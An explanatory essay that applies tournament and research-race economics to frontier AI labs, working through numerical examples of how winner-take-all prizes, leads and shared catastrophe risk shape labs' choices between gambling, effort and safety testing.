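# Do winner-take-all incentives push AI developers toward riskier research strategies?

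## What counts as a riskier research strategy?

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. These companies, known as frontier labs, compete for customers, researchers and investors, and much of the reward may go to whichever lab reaches the next big advance first. Economists have modelled competitions like this since around 1980, mostly with patents, promotions and sport in mind. A common worry about AI, which draws on their work, is that a lab may take risks it would otherwise avoid if nearly all of the reward goes to the winner. "Risk" here can mean that a project fails and its owner loses money, or that an AI system causes a disaster for people who had no part in building it.

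### Contests and prizes

A **winner-take-all contest** gives all or nearly all of the reward to the best or first performer. If twenty people apply for one job, only one gets the salary, however close the others came. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) say that research often works this way. A patent rewards only the first inventor, and even without patents the first firm to develop a product often takes most of the profit. They call the winner-takes-all assumption an idealisation, since inferior inventions do earn something, though disproportionately little. It is also an idealisation for AI, since a lab in second place still has paying customers.

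A **tournament** is any competition in which rewards depend on rank, whether or not the winner takes everything. Bourg, in *Socio-economics of sport*, gives an example from professional tennis, in which Rafael Nadal earned 1.1 million euros for beating Roger Federer, who earned 550,000. A fruit picker paid by the basket is not in a tournament, because the pay doesn't depend on how many baskets other pickers fill.

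The **prize gap** is the difference between what the winner and a loser receive, which is 550,000 euros in the tennis example. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, give an office example, a vice-president whose salary triples on the day of promotion to president. They interpret the president's salary as a prize, since nobody's skills triple in a day, and this prize gives everyone lower down a reason to work hard for years.

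An **equilibrium** is a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own choice. It can be bad for everyone in it. When the whole audience at a concert is standing, anyone who sits down sees nothing, so everyone stays standing, although they would all see just as well and be more comfortable if everyone sat. One way out is a **common rule** that binds every competitor at once, such as an usher getting the whole hall to sit. For AI labs, the rule would be a limit on speed or a safety duty that applies to all of them.

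Lazear and Rosen put these pieces together in a model with two workers. Each chooses how hard to work, luck adds something or takes something away, and the higher total wins. In equilibrium each worker's choice satisfies

C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

where μ is the worker's effort, C′(μ) is the cost of a little more of it, W₁ and W₂ are the winner's and loser's prizes, and g(0) is how much a little more effort raises the chance of winning when the two are level. Double the prize gap and each worker will put up with twice the extra cost. Pay both workers 10,000 more, win or lose, and neither works any harder. In this model the size of the prizes decides only whether people enter the contest; the gap decides what they do once they are in it.

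### Effort, spread and safety effort

A lab's research strategy bundles together several decisions, and three of them matter here.

**Effort** means work or resources that a competitor uses up to raise its expected performance or speed. For an AI lab, the obvious example is computing power. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its chips among serving customers, making models more capable, and making them safer. Moving chips from customers to capability research is effort in this sense because the lab gives up service today to get a stronger model sooner. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a lab at full speed puts half its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety research.

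**Spread** is how widely a project's possible results vary around their average. Suppose a lab can train its next model with the same method as its last one and be fairly sure of scoring about 70 on some test, or try an untested method that is equally likely to score 40 or 100. Both methods average 70, but the untested one has far more spread. Dasgupta and Maskin define a riskier research project as one with the same average result but more spread. Their "result" can be the quality of an invention or how soon it arrives, so a method that might deliver a model this year or not for a decade also has high spread.

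A wider spread of possible results may or may not cost extra. Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016) observe in *Grind or Gamble?* that choosing a volatile share over a steady one seems to be free, whereas developing an original product design takes time and money. An untested training method looks more like the product design. Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on how the reward changes with the result. A **convex payoff** rises faster at the top than it falls at the bottom, so a gamble can be worth more than getting its average result for certain. An executive's stock options, for example, pay more the higher the share price climbs, but once the price is below a set level, a further fall costs the executive nothing.

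**Safety effort** is time, money or computing power spent on lowering the chance of catastrophe at the expense of speed. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic delayed the training of its newest model by at least six weeks, according to *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (InfoQ, 2026), a Chinese technology report. It also began a trial in which it will not use a new frontier model for research on improving later models until 14 days after training ends. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a legislature set the waiting period for internal use, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. A lab that cuts its testing from 30 days to 10 reduces its safety effort and gains 20 days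 on its rivals.

The trade-off between safety and speed is an assumption that may not hold, because some safety work makes a product better and so helps a lab win. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) needs only the weaker premise that safety work, even if it speeds up development, does so less than other uses of the same money would.

The three decisions also affect one another. In Gan's baseline scenario, faster capability research makes a catastrophe more likely even when the share of computing power going to safety stays the same, because stronger models arrive before researchers have learned enough about controlling them. Greater effort alone can therefore be dangerous in an AI lab, even though it looks harmless in the example of office promotions.

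### Who bears the loss

If the untested training method scores 40, the lab has wasted some money and some months. That is a **private failure**, a bad result borne only by the developer whose project failed. A **shared catastrophe** is a disaster caused by one developer that destroys value for all developers and for outsiders, as might happen if people lost control of a very capable AI system. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) contrasts standard models of investment races, which cap a firm's financial loss at what it invested, with a disaster from an advanced AI, which would hit both the winner and the loser.

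Writers on contests sometimes call an increase in spread an increase in "risk" without saying who is exposed to it, as Andersson and colleagues complain in a footnote. The same confusion turns up in work on AI. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies race for a prize of 100 and choose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in each round. Unsafe choices are faster, but they add to the chance that the winner suffers a setback. That setback harms only the winner, so the label "Unsafe" does not make the game's results evidence about shared catastrophe, though we may learn a good deal about gambling from them.

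Models of catastrophe usually use a **hazard**, the rate at which a catastrophe can occur given that none has occurred yet. Gan calculates that a hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of about 11 percent over a year. The **hazard externality** is the part of this danger that a lab ignores because it falls on others. With three labs in Gan's model, each counts only a third of the hazard when it decides how fast to go, and none counts harm to the public.

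Spread and danger can vary separately, as these examples show.

| | Little danger to others | Serious danger to others |
|---|---|---|
| **Low spread** | A lab uses a familiar training method to make an existing customer-service model cheaper to run, and tests it fully before release. | A lab trains a much stronger model by a familiar method, then puts it to work on internal research with its safeguards off. |
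| **High spread** | A lab bets a year's research budget on an untested training method, using small models on isolated machines. | A lab uses an untested method to train its most capable model yet, and shortens safety testing to beat a rival's launch. |

The top-right cell is the easiest to overlook because the project doesn't feel like a gamble. The lab gets roughly the result it expects. There is some reason to think that labs take on such projects. Two AI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that safeguards have often been missing when labs run models internally. In the bottom-left cell, by contrast, the lab may well lose the whole year's budget, but nobody outside the company would have cause to complain.

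Real projects will not fall evenly into the four cells. Gan separates the danger of using a model from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties are not yet known. Applying an untested method to a frontier model probably adds to the second danger, so high spread and high danger may often occur together. How often they do is an empirical question.

### Two bodies of theory

Tournament theory covers both effort and spread, meaning how widely results vary. In Lazear and Rosen's model, workers choose only their effort, and Lazear and Rosen note in a footnote that workers have no control over spread. Hvide's *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (2002) lets contestants choose both. Cabral's *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (2003) has firms in a long race choose between low-variance and high-variance technologies.

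AI race models cover speed and safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams give up safety to get ahead, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop, and a disaster permanently ends the profits of both. Fudenberg and Koh note that older models of research races had no such shared hazard.

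Large prizes make contestants gamble, but this doesn't establish that they make labs cut safety work, which is a different kind of gamble. The loser of a tournament receives the same prize however far behind they finish. This limits the loss from a failed bet, which is a large part of what makes the bet attractive. A shared catastrophe has no such limit, because it destroys both the loser's prize and the winner's prize that the lab was cutting corners to win. This ought to make a rational lab more careful than a contestant who risks only losing the tournament. However, a careless rival can still ruin a careful lab, so caution is worth less to that lab than it would be if it were working alone.

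I don't think anyone can tell which pull is stronger without a model, and the models' results conflict. Tan finds that making a shared disaster larger does not deter the race, while Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough hazard rules out a permanent race. So the claim that gambling leads to catastrophe needs an argument of its own.

### The question, stated precisely

The question is whether a rational lab takes more risk when the prize gap is larger than it would under a flatter reward. "Risk" has two meanings here, and the answer could differ between them. A larger gap might lead the lab to choose a strategy with a wider spread of outcomes, or it might lead the lab to accept a higher chance of shared catastrophe, by cutting safety effort or going faster.

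"Rational" means that the lab picks whatever gives it the best expected payoff, given what its rivals do. If a lab runs enormous risks only because its founders are overconfident, the prize gap did not cause those risks. "The same lab" matters because winner-take-all fields may attract people who like to gamble, and a comparison of different labs would not separate this effect from the prize's effect on a lab's choices. The answer may also depend on whether the lab is the **leader**, the competitor currently ahead, or the **laggard**, the one currently behind.

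A "flatter reward" should divide the same total more evenly. In the experiment by Andersson and colleagues, three contestants always compete for 360 Danish crowns, which either go entirely to the winner or are split 150, 120 and 90. Holding the total fixed matters even more when a catastrophe is possible. If two evenly matched labs compete for a winner-take-all reward of 100, and a catastrophe would leave both with nothing, each lab expects 50. Raising its chance of winning by ten percentage points adds about 10 to a lab's expected reward, while one extra percentage point of catastrophe risk subtracts about 0.5. If the reward is split 60 to 40, the ten points add only 2 but the extra risk still subtracts 0.5, so trading safety for speed is much less worthwhile. If the winner takes everything but the total is only 20, the prize gap is again 20 and the ten points again add 2. But each lab now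 has only 10 to lose, so the extra risk subtracts 0.1, and trading safety for speed is as worthwhile as it was when the winner took 100.

According to *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024), Hvide's model predicts that contestants in a winner-take-all tournament take the maximum risk whatever the size of the prize gap. If labs behave this way, a study comparing a large gap with a small one would find no effect on the spread of results, because both gaps would lead labs to take as much risk as they can. The study would miss that paying by rank caused all of the risk-taking.

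## Why does a prize for first place reward gambling, and for whom?

Suppose a lab knows that its only rival will release a model scoring 10 on some test, and that the higher score wins a prize of 100. The lab can run only one project. A safe project will score 9 for certain. A risky project is equally likely to score 13 or 3, so it averages 8. The lab should choose the risky project despite its lower average score, because it wins half the time and earns 50 on average, while the safe project always loses.

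The choice reverses if customers pay by the point, or if the rival is weaker.

| How the lab earns money | Safe project (9) | Risky project (13 or 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Prize of 100, rival scores 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Prize of 100, rival scores 8 | 100 | 50 |
| 10 for every point | 90 | 80 |

A prize for first place gives a lab that is behind a reason to gamble and a lab that is ahead a reason to play safe. When customers pay by the point, every point is worth the same, so only the lab's average score matters. With a prize of 100 for first place, the effect of a gamble depends on the rival's score. If the lab has 9 points and its rival has 10, rising to 13 wins the prize, while falling to 3 loses nothing because the lab was going to lose anyway. This is a convex payoff. If the rival has 8, the lab is already winning, so rising to 13 gains nothing and falling to 3 loses the prize.

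A laggard that is sure to lose with the safe project should take almost any gamble. If the risky project had only a 1 percent chance of scoring 13 and otherwise scored 3, its average score would be 3.1. It would still be the better choice, because it would earn 1 on average and the safe project would earn 0.

The lab usually won't know its rival's score in advance. Suppose the rival is equally likely to score 8 or 10. The safe and risky projects then each have a 50% chance of beating the rival, so the gamble doesn't change the lab's chance of winning against one evenly matched opponent.

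### Why the number of rivals matters

If there is a second rival, also equally likely to score 8 or 10, the safe project wins only when both rivals score 8, which happens one time in four. The risky project still wins half the time, because a score of 13 beats any number of rivals who can't score more than 10. With three such rivals, the safe project's chance drops to one in eight, while the risky project's stays at one in two.

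In any contest among n equal competitors, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If only one competitor keeps widening the range of its possible results in both directions, it will end up far above everyone else about half the time and far below them the other half. Its chance of winning therefore approaches 1/2, however many rivals it has. That is no improvement with two competitors, but the chance rises from 33 percent to nearly 50 with three, and from 10 percent to nearly 50 with ten.

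March (1991), in *Exploration and exploitation*, simulated an organisation competing for first place against identical rivals, with results that follow a bell curve. Against one rival, the organisation has a better-than-even chance of winning if its average result is higher, whatever the spread of its results. Against several, a wide enough spread can make up for a lower average. As the number of rivals grows, the same increase in spread makes up for a larger shortfall in the average, and with infinitely many rivals the average stops mattering.

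More spread can still help an underdog with only one rival, though it can't make the underdog a favourite. If both have the same spread and the underdog's average is one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) lower, the underdog wins about 24 percent of the time. Raising the underdog's spread to five times the rival's increases that to about 42 percent.

March concluded that learning, through experience and careful analysis, usually makes an organisation's results more reliable, which protects it from finishing last. But if the organisation becomes reliable by giving up its occasional brilliant result, its chance of finishing first can fall even as its average improves.

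In contests with several winners, the best spread of possible results depends on the share of contestants who win. According to *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, a wider spread helps when fewer than half of the contestants win, and a narrower spread helps when more than half do. A very wide spread puts a contestant in the top group about half the time. That greatly improves the chances of someone competing for a scholarship that goes to one applicant in ten, but it hurts someone sitting an exam that six in ten candidates pass.

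These results also hold when everyone can choose. If few contestants win, a wider spread is each contestant's best reply to whatever the others do, so they all gamble. But if equal competitors all widen their spread by the same amount, each again has a 1/n chance of winning. If the wider spread also lowers their average, as in the example of 13 or 3, they all do worse work without becoming more likely to win.

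Inviting more people to compete may not produce a better winner. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) models a firm choosing its next chief executive, either from its own staff alone or from a pool that includes outsiders. When competition among the insiders is already fierce, adding outsiders makes the candidates take more risk without improving the expected quality of the winner. If the outsiders are less likely to be capable, the firm can do better by leaving them out, even though one of them might be the best candidate.

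### Small gains and deep losses

A laggard could design a better gamble than the one on 13 or 3. It needs only slightly more than 10 to beat a rival on 10, so the other three points are wasted. If it could choose any gamble that averages 8, it could score just over 10 four times in five and 0 the fifth time, which would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent. If the worst result could be as low as −90, for example because a faulty product does great damage, it could win 98 percent of the time by scoring just over 10. For a given average, a larger possible loss allows a better chance of winning.

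Gambles of this shape have a negative skew, meaning most results lie close together and a few lie far below them. *Ranking games and gambling* (Anderson, 2011) finds a negative skew in a model of fund managers who can pick stocks or follow the market. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) models contestants who can improve their performance immediately by doing something that may later bring a large loss. It finds that contestants take more of this risk when there are more competitors and when the standings are closer.

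Skipping a safety test can be a similar gamble. The lab usually gains a few weeks, but occasionally something goes very wrong. But in both of these models, the large loss falls only on the contestant who took the risk.

Even without a rival, a firm may gamble because limited liability means its owners can lose no more than they put in. For example, a company might have 20 of its owners' money, 80 that it has borrowed, and a choice of two investments. The first will return 110 for certain. The second is equally likely to return 200 or nothing, an average of 100. After repaying the 80, the owners keep 30 from the first investment. From the second they keep 120 or nothing, an average of 60, so they prefer it. The lenders get back 80 from the first but only 40 on average from the second. The riskier choice therefore gains the owners 30 on average and loses the lenders 40, a combined loss of 10.

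Bankruptcy and a winner-take-all prize reinforce each other in encouraging gambles. Suppose that the gamble that wins 98 percent of the time leads to 10,000 in damage to customers the other 2 percent. A firm that had to pay in full would expect to gain 98 from the prize and pay 200 for the damage, so it would turn the gamble down. A firm with assets of only 50 would go bankrupt after paying 50, so it expects to pay only 1 for the damage. Its expected net gain is 97, and it accepts. The prize already makes a bad defeat no worse for the firm than a narrow one, and bankruptcy also spares it from paying for most of the damage.

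### Leaders and laggards in a long race

The examples so far involve a single contest, but frontier labs release model after model, and a lab that is behind this year may be ahead next year. It is therefore unclear whether a laggard should gamble when it could catch up slowly, or whether a leader should avoid risk when a bigger lead might be valuable.

Cabral's 2003 model of an endless race gives sufficient conditions for a pattern familiar from sport, in which the leader chooses the safe technology and the laggard, with nothing to lose, chooses the risky one. Cabral and Anderson's *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (2004, published in a journal in 2007) models two players who at every moment choose how much the gap between them will fluctuate, but can't change which way it moves on average. Each player's income rises with its lead, but only up to a limit. Patient players play safe when they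 are far enough ahead and gamble when they are far enough behind.

An equation in a related model by Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, helps to explain why the size of the lead and the players' patience both matter. Two firms share a total profit of 1 in each period. When the firms' research projects are equally promising, a firm that is s steps ahead satisfies

v(s) − ½[v(s−1) + v(s+1)] = (1 − δ)/(2δφ) × [p(s) − v(s)]

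In this equation, p(s) is the firm's profit this period, and v(s) is the average profit it expects over the whole race, with later periods counting for less. The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures the firm's patience, and φ is the chance that the gap grows by one step in a period, which is also the chance that it shrinks by one step. The left side is what the firm would lose, on average, from a fair coin toss that moved the gap one step in either direction. The right side is positive whenever the firm's profit today is higher than the average it expects over the race.

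A firm that is far ahead takes the whole profit today, so p(s) is 1. Its profit can't rise and may fall if the rival catches up, so v(s) is below 1 and the firm dislikes the coin toss. For a firm that is far behind, p(s) is 0 and profit can only rise, so it likes the coin toss.

The result extends to small leads if the firms are patient. A very patient firm cares mostly about the distant future, when either firm might be in front, so it expects about half of the profit over the whole race. A leader that earns more than half today therefore plays safe to protect its position. An impatient firm cares mostly about the next few periods, so its choice depends on how profit changes with the lead. The leader still plays safe if each further step adds less profit than the one before, but a firm slightly ahead may prefer to gamble if each step adds more.

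Both players may gamble when neither is far ahead. Cabral and Anderson give a condition under which this happens, and a dominant player then emerges quickly. Price competition is a plausible reason. Suppose two firms with equally good products undercut each other until each earns 10, whereas a firm with a clearly better product would earn 100 and leave the other with nothing. A coin toss to decide which firm gets the better product would be worth 50 to each on average. The rule that leaders play safe is therefore a poor guide to a close race, because the firm in front may have very little to protect.

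Real competitors can also give up. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a winner-take-all race in which two contestants pay a running cost for as long as they stay in. At any moment, only the one in front can win. Each can advance at a steady rate or make a risky move. The laggard makes the risky move however low its average return, and drops out once the gap becomes too large. The leader's choice depends on how good the risky move is.

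If the risky move is no faster on average than the steady one, the leader never uses it. If it is much faster, both contestants always use it because it is a worthwhile investment. If it is only somewhat faster, the leader plays safe at first but starts to gamble, even with a comfortable lead, when the laggard is close to quitting, in the hope of pushing it out.

In Liu's model, a larger prize also makes a laggard gamble for longer, even if it doesn't change which project the laggard prefers on a given day. The size of the prize has no such effect in a single contest. The laggard gambles until it quits, and the larger the prize is relative to the running cost, the further behind it can fall before quitting. If it had no risky option, it would quit as soon as it fell slightly behind.

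### Why a laggard may choose a worse path

A laggard can gamble by choosing a project whose success doesn't depend on the same things as the leader's, even if the project isn't especially risky in itself. In Cabral's 2000 model, each firm has a fixed research budget and chooses one of two paths in every period. Firms on the same path succeed or fail together, while firms on different paths have independent results. His example is two laboratories looking for a better superconductor, each deciding what kind of ceramic to test. Whether a given ceramic works doesn't depend on which laboratory tests it.

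Suppose path A succeeds half the time, path B succeeds 40 percent of the time, and the leader is on A. A laggard that also takes A will never catch up, because the gap can't change. If it takes B, it gains a step when B works and A fails, a 20 percent chance (0.4 × 0.5). It loses a step when A works and B fails, a 30 percent chance (0.5 × 0.6). On average, the laggard falls a tenth of a step further behind each period. But B gives it a chance to catch up, and if it is already far behind, losing another step makes little difference.

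The leader wants to copy the laggard, for the opposite reason. Since each wants to outguess the other, both choose at random in equilibrium, but the leader takes the better path more than half the time and the laggard less than half. The leader therefore tends to pull further ahead, even though both firms spend the same amount on research.

Cabral proves this for paths that are almost equally promising. If one path is much better than the other, both firms take it. The result also depends on having only two firms. In a sailing race between two boats, the leader does best by matching the other boat's moves, so that luck affects both alike. With many boats, the best tactic is much more complicated, and Cabral suspects that research races are similar. Timing may matter too, since he assumes that both firms choose at once. A leader that could see the laggard's choice first could probably stay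 ahead more easily.

### Why society also wants some gambling

Some gambling in research may benefit society, even if prizes can distort research by encouraging it. Research differs from most work in that society can use the best result and ignore the others. If two laboratories each develop a vaccine, everyone can have the better one. Dasgupta and Maskin therefore model the value of two projects to society as the higher of their two scores.

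In the earlier example, the safe project scores 9 and the gamble scores 13 or 3 with equal probability. If two labs both play safe, the best score is 9. If both gamble independently, at least one of them scores 13 three times out of four, so the expected best score is 10.5, although each gamble averages only 8. If one lab gambles and the other plays safe, the expected best score rises to 11, because the safe project still scores 9 when the gamble fails.

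When three labs compete for a fixed prize, the result is fairly close to what is best for society. Each lab does better by gambling whatever the other two do, so all three gamble, and the expected best score is 11.75. Two gambles and one safe project would raise it to 12, while three safe projects would give only 9.

Competition can lead labs to choose projects with too much spread or too little, depending on how much each project takes from rivals. If the winner receives the full value of the invention, a lab's gain from switching projects equals society's gain plus whatever its rivals lose. Competition therefore favours projects that take more from rivals.

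Dasgupta and Maskin give a case in which a firm gains more from switching to a riskier project than society does. One firm's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5, and its rival can choose the same range or a wider one from 3 to 6. Choosing the wider range raises the rival's expected reward by about 0.28 and lowers the first firm's by about 0.06, so society gains only about 0.22. Unusual projects cost more in their model, and if the switch costs 0.25, the rival will still make it and society will be worse off.

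They prove that firms take too much risk whenever very good results are not too rare compared with slightly less good ones. *Is the Market Biased Against Risky R&D?* (Klette and de Meza, 1986) reaches a similar conclusion for patent races. If an invention is equally likely to arrive before or after its average date by any given amount of time, competition produces either the best amount of risk for society or too much. *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) shows that the skew of the results determines how far private and social choices differ. The general claim that competition makes research too risky is therefore too strong.

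Competition can also lead to too little risk. *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios* (Cabral, 1994) finds this in a simple contest to develop a new product. For example, a safe project might succeed nine times in ten and be worth 10, while a risky one succeeds two times in ten and is worth 20. If two firms both choose the safe project, each expects 4.95. A firm that switched to the risky project would expect only 4, so neither switches.

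Yet society would gain from a switch, because the expected value of the best result would rise from 9.9 to 11.2. A second safe project is useful only if the first one fails, so it adds just 0.9 to the expected value of having one. Its owner still expects 4.95, most of which the rival would otherwise have earned. When rivals are likely to succeed with the safe project, competition makes too many firms choose it.

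Firms may also choose projects that are too similar. A firm that tries something different helps society by making it less likely that every firm fails, but it ignores the part of that benefit that goes to its rival. For this reason, Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that researchers work on projects that are far too similar. The two firms in their model start level, which may be why the model doesn't show a lagging firm choosing a different approach from the leader's. *The road not taken*, a later model of research portfolios, finds that fiercer competition between products leads firms to duplicate less of each other's research and try a wider variety of approaches.

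The case that competition makes research too fast is more consistent. In *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026), each firm in a patent race can choose, at a cost, any probability of making a breakthrough by each date. In equilibrium, a breakthrough by any given date is at least as likely as would be best for society. A firm that finishes a week before its rival takes the entire prize, even though society gets the breakthrough only a week sooner.

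### When a failed gamble harms everyone

All of these arguments for gambling assume that a failed project can be ignored. That assumption is false when one lab's failure causes a shared catastrophe, because the catastrophe also destroys the value of even the best results at other labs.

Suppose each gamble on a score of 13 or 3 also carries some chance of a disaster that reduces every lab's score to 0. Two gambles are still better for society than two safe projects if that chance is below about 7.4 percent per project. But a disaster would also harm outsiders. If that harm equaled 1,000 points, the limit would fall to about 0.07 percent, or roughly 1 in 1,350.

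The risk of disaster also makes extra labs less valuable. Without that risk, each additional independent gamble raises the expected best score towards 13. With a 1 percent chance of disaster per gamble, and no damage to outsiders, the expected result peaks at about 12.1 with six labs, then falls as more join. The sixth or seventh lab adds as much danger as the first but little to the best score, because another lab has probably already reached 13.

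This changes the conclusion only for gambles that endanger other people. Society should still welcome a gamble that risks only the lab's own money, but the prize gives a lagging lab little reason to prefer such gambles to dangerous ones. If the lab's risky project carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, its expected prize falls from 50 to 49.5, still far more than the 0 it would earn by playing safe.

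## What happens when rivals choose effort and riskiness together?

The contestants described so far choose how big a gamble to take while their effort stays fixed, but real contestants choose both. In 1829 the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held the Rainhill Trials to find the best locomotive design. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) contrasts a horse-powered entry, which was fairly predictable, with the first tank locomotive, which could have beaten every other entry or broken down. Each builder also had to decide how much time and money to put into the machine.

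Hvide models a contest in which two equal players choose both effort and riskiness. When effort is fixed, neither player has a reason to gamble, since each wins half the time either way. Hvide finds that when the players also choose their effort, they gamble as much as they can, because gambling lets them work less.

### Why luck discourages effort

In equilibrium, as in Lazear and Rosen's model, the marginal cost of effort equals the prize gap multiplied by g(0), which is larger when a near tie is more likely. Near ties matter because a little extra effort changes the winner only when the two players would otherwise finish almost level.

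Suppose each player's luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two players' luck then follows a wider bell curve, with standard deviation σ√2. The height of that wider curve at zero is 1/(2σ√π), so the condition for equilibrium becomes

C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) / (2σ√π)

If the spread σ doubles, near ties become half as common, and a little more effort is worth half as much.

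For example, let effort μ cost μ²/2, so that C′(μ) = μ, and let the prize gap be 2√π, or about 3.5. The formula then gives an effort of 1/σ. With a spread of 1, each player's effort is 1. An extra 0.1 of effort would raise a player's chance of winning by 2.8 percentage points, a gain worth about 0.1, which is also roughly what the extra effort would cost. With a spread of 4, the same extra effort would add only 0.7 points, so each player stops at an effort of 0.25.

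### Why both players choose the widest spread

Now let each player choose a spread of 1 or 4. They see each other's choice and then decide how hard to work.

The players work equally hard whatever spreads they choose. Extra effort changes the outcome only in a near tie, and a near tie always involves both players, so both gain the same amount from working a little more. Because effort is also equally burdensome for both, they choose the same amount of it. Equal players who work equally hard each win half the time, so a player's choice of spread changes how much both players work but not that player's chance of winning.

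| Spreads chosen | Effort of each player | Cost of that effort | Half the prize gap, less the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.27 |
| One 1, the other 4 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 1.71 |
| Both 4 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.74 |

If the rival has chosen a spread of 1, a player who widens its own spread from 1 to 4 raises its expected gain from 1.27 to 1.71. If the rival has chosen 4, the same move raises it from 1.71 to 1.74. Both players therefore choose 4, and effort falls to a quarter of what it would have been if both had chosen 1.

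The result depends on whether spread is capped. If it is, both players choose the maximum spread, and the formula above gives their effort. If there is no cap, either player can always gain by widening its spread further, so effort falls to zero and the contest becomes a lottery.

Both players would be better off if they agreed to work less, but each would be tempted to break the agreement and win by working a little harder. Choosing a wide spread of outcomes removes most of that temptation, because a little extra work then barely raises the chance of winning. Kräkel (2007), in *Optimal Risk Taking in an Uneven Tournament Game with Risk Averse Players*, calls this implicit collusion.

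When both workers gamble, an employer who needs the output of both may lose a great deal, because it pays the same two salaries for a quarter of the output on average. Hvide proposes giving the top prize to the most moderate result. Society may still gain from the gambling if it needs only the better of the two results. In the example, that result's expected value rises from 1.56 to 2.51, even though each player works much less.

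Players who dislike uncertainty would still choose risky strategies. They have an even chance of receiving the winner's or the loser's prize however widely output varies, so a wider spread of output doesn't make their income more uncertain. Kräkel also distinguishes the risk a player chooses from the risk to the player's income.

Suppose the players also earn 0.5 for each unit of output. Effort then never falls below 0.5, however wide the spread. It is 1.5 when both players have a spread of 1 and 0.75 when both have a spread of 4. Players who care only about their average income still choose the widest spread, because it saves them work they would otherwise do to win the prize. Players who dislike uncertainty now have a reason to choose a narrower spread, since a bad result lowers their pay even if they would have lost the prize anyway.

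### Gambles that require effort

*Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2022), an earlier version of the paper that describes the Rainhill Trials, finds that the chance to gamble can make people work harder. In its model, any number of players compete for a single prize of 1. Each player chooses an effort and may then take any fair gamble, meaning one whose average output equals that effort, as long as output can't fall below zero.

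The comparison is with a contest without luck, in which the hardest worker always wins. Nobody can settle on a fixed effort, because a rival who knew it would work slightly harder. The players therefore vary their effort at random, which is wasteful when each extra unit of work is more of a burden than the last. If the burden is the square of effort, for example, working at 0 half the time and at 1 the other half gives an average burden of 0.5, while a steady 0.5 gives only 0.25. Players who can gamble don't need to vary their effort, since the gamble already makes their output unpredictable. They can work steadily and get more done for the same burden.

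Gambling also weakens competition, as it does in Hvide's model. In the contest without luck, players spend so much on effort that they make no profit on average, whereas players who can gamble do make a profit on average. Which effect is stronger depends on the number of players. With n players who can gamble, equilibrium effort x satisfies x × C′(x) = 1/n, where C(x) is the cost of effort. If C(x) = x², the results are as follows.

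| Number of players | Average effort without gambling | Effort with gambling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.316 |
| 6 | 0.286 | 0.289 |
| 20 | 0.095 | 0.158 |

Being able to gamble makes players work less in a two-player contest and considerably more in a twenty-player one. The paper gives five players as the turning point for this cost function, but its formulas give six. It also proves that in a large enough contest, gambling raises effort whenever each extra unit of work costs more than the last.

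This result differs from Hvide's mainly because output has a floor. If output can't fall below zero, a player who does no work has an average output of zero and so can't gamble. A large possible success requires a high average, which requires work. When Kim and colleagues let output fall further, effort drops. With two players and the same costs, effort is 0.5 if the floor is 0, about 0.21 if it is −1, and about 0.02 if it is −10. Without a floor, effort is zero, as in Hvide's model. Raising the floor above zero increases effort, which reaches 0.71 at a floor of about 0.35. At that point, the cost of the work equals each player's expected prize.

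### When one player starts ahead

Hvide's argument depends on the players being equal, because only then does spread leave their chances of winning unchanged. Kräkel and Sliwka (2001), in *Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments*, give one player more ability, which they note could also represent a lead. Spread then changes how hard both players work and shifts some of the leader's chance of winning to the laggard.

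Suppose effort again costs μ²/2, the prize gap is about 3.5, and each player can choose a spread of 1 or 4. If the lead is less than about 0.3, both players gamble, as in Hvide's model. The leader gives up a small part of its advantage in order to work less. With a larger lead, the advantage is worth more to the leader than the work that gambling would save, so the leader plays safe while the laggard gambles. A lead of 0.3 is less than a third of the safer project's standard deviation, so in this example Hvide's result holds only when the players are almost level. According to Kräkel, Hvide gives a numerical example with the same pattern.

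A large lead also reverses the effect of spread on effort. Suppose the lead is 4. If both play safe, the laggard has a 0.2 percent chance of winning, so neither player has much reason to work, and each player's effort is 0.02. If the laggard gambles, its chance rises to about 17 percent. Near ties become much more likely, so extra effort is more likely to decide the winner, and both players raise their effort to 0.21. In general, effort is highest when the standard deviation of the difference in luck equals the lead.

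The published version, *Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments* (2004), reports that both players may also choose low risk, because a laggard with little hope of winning might prefer a contest that takes less effort. With a lead of 4 in this example, the prize gap would have to be about 25 times larger for that to happen. But with a prize gap that large, the laggard would do better to work hard enough to overtake the leader, so the two players would no longer work equally hard, as the argument requires. The finding that the leader chooses low risk and the laggard chooses high risk is much better supported.

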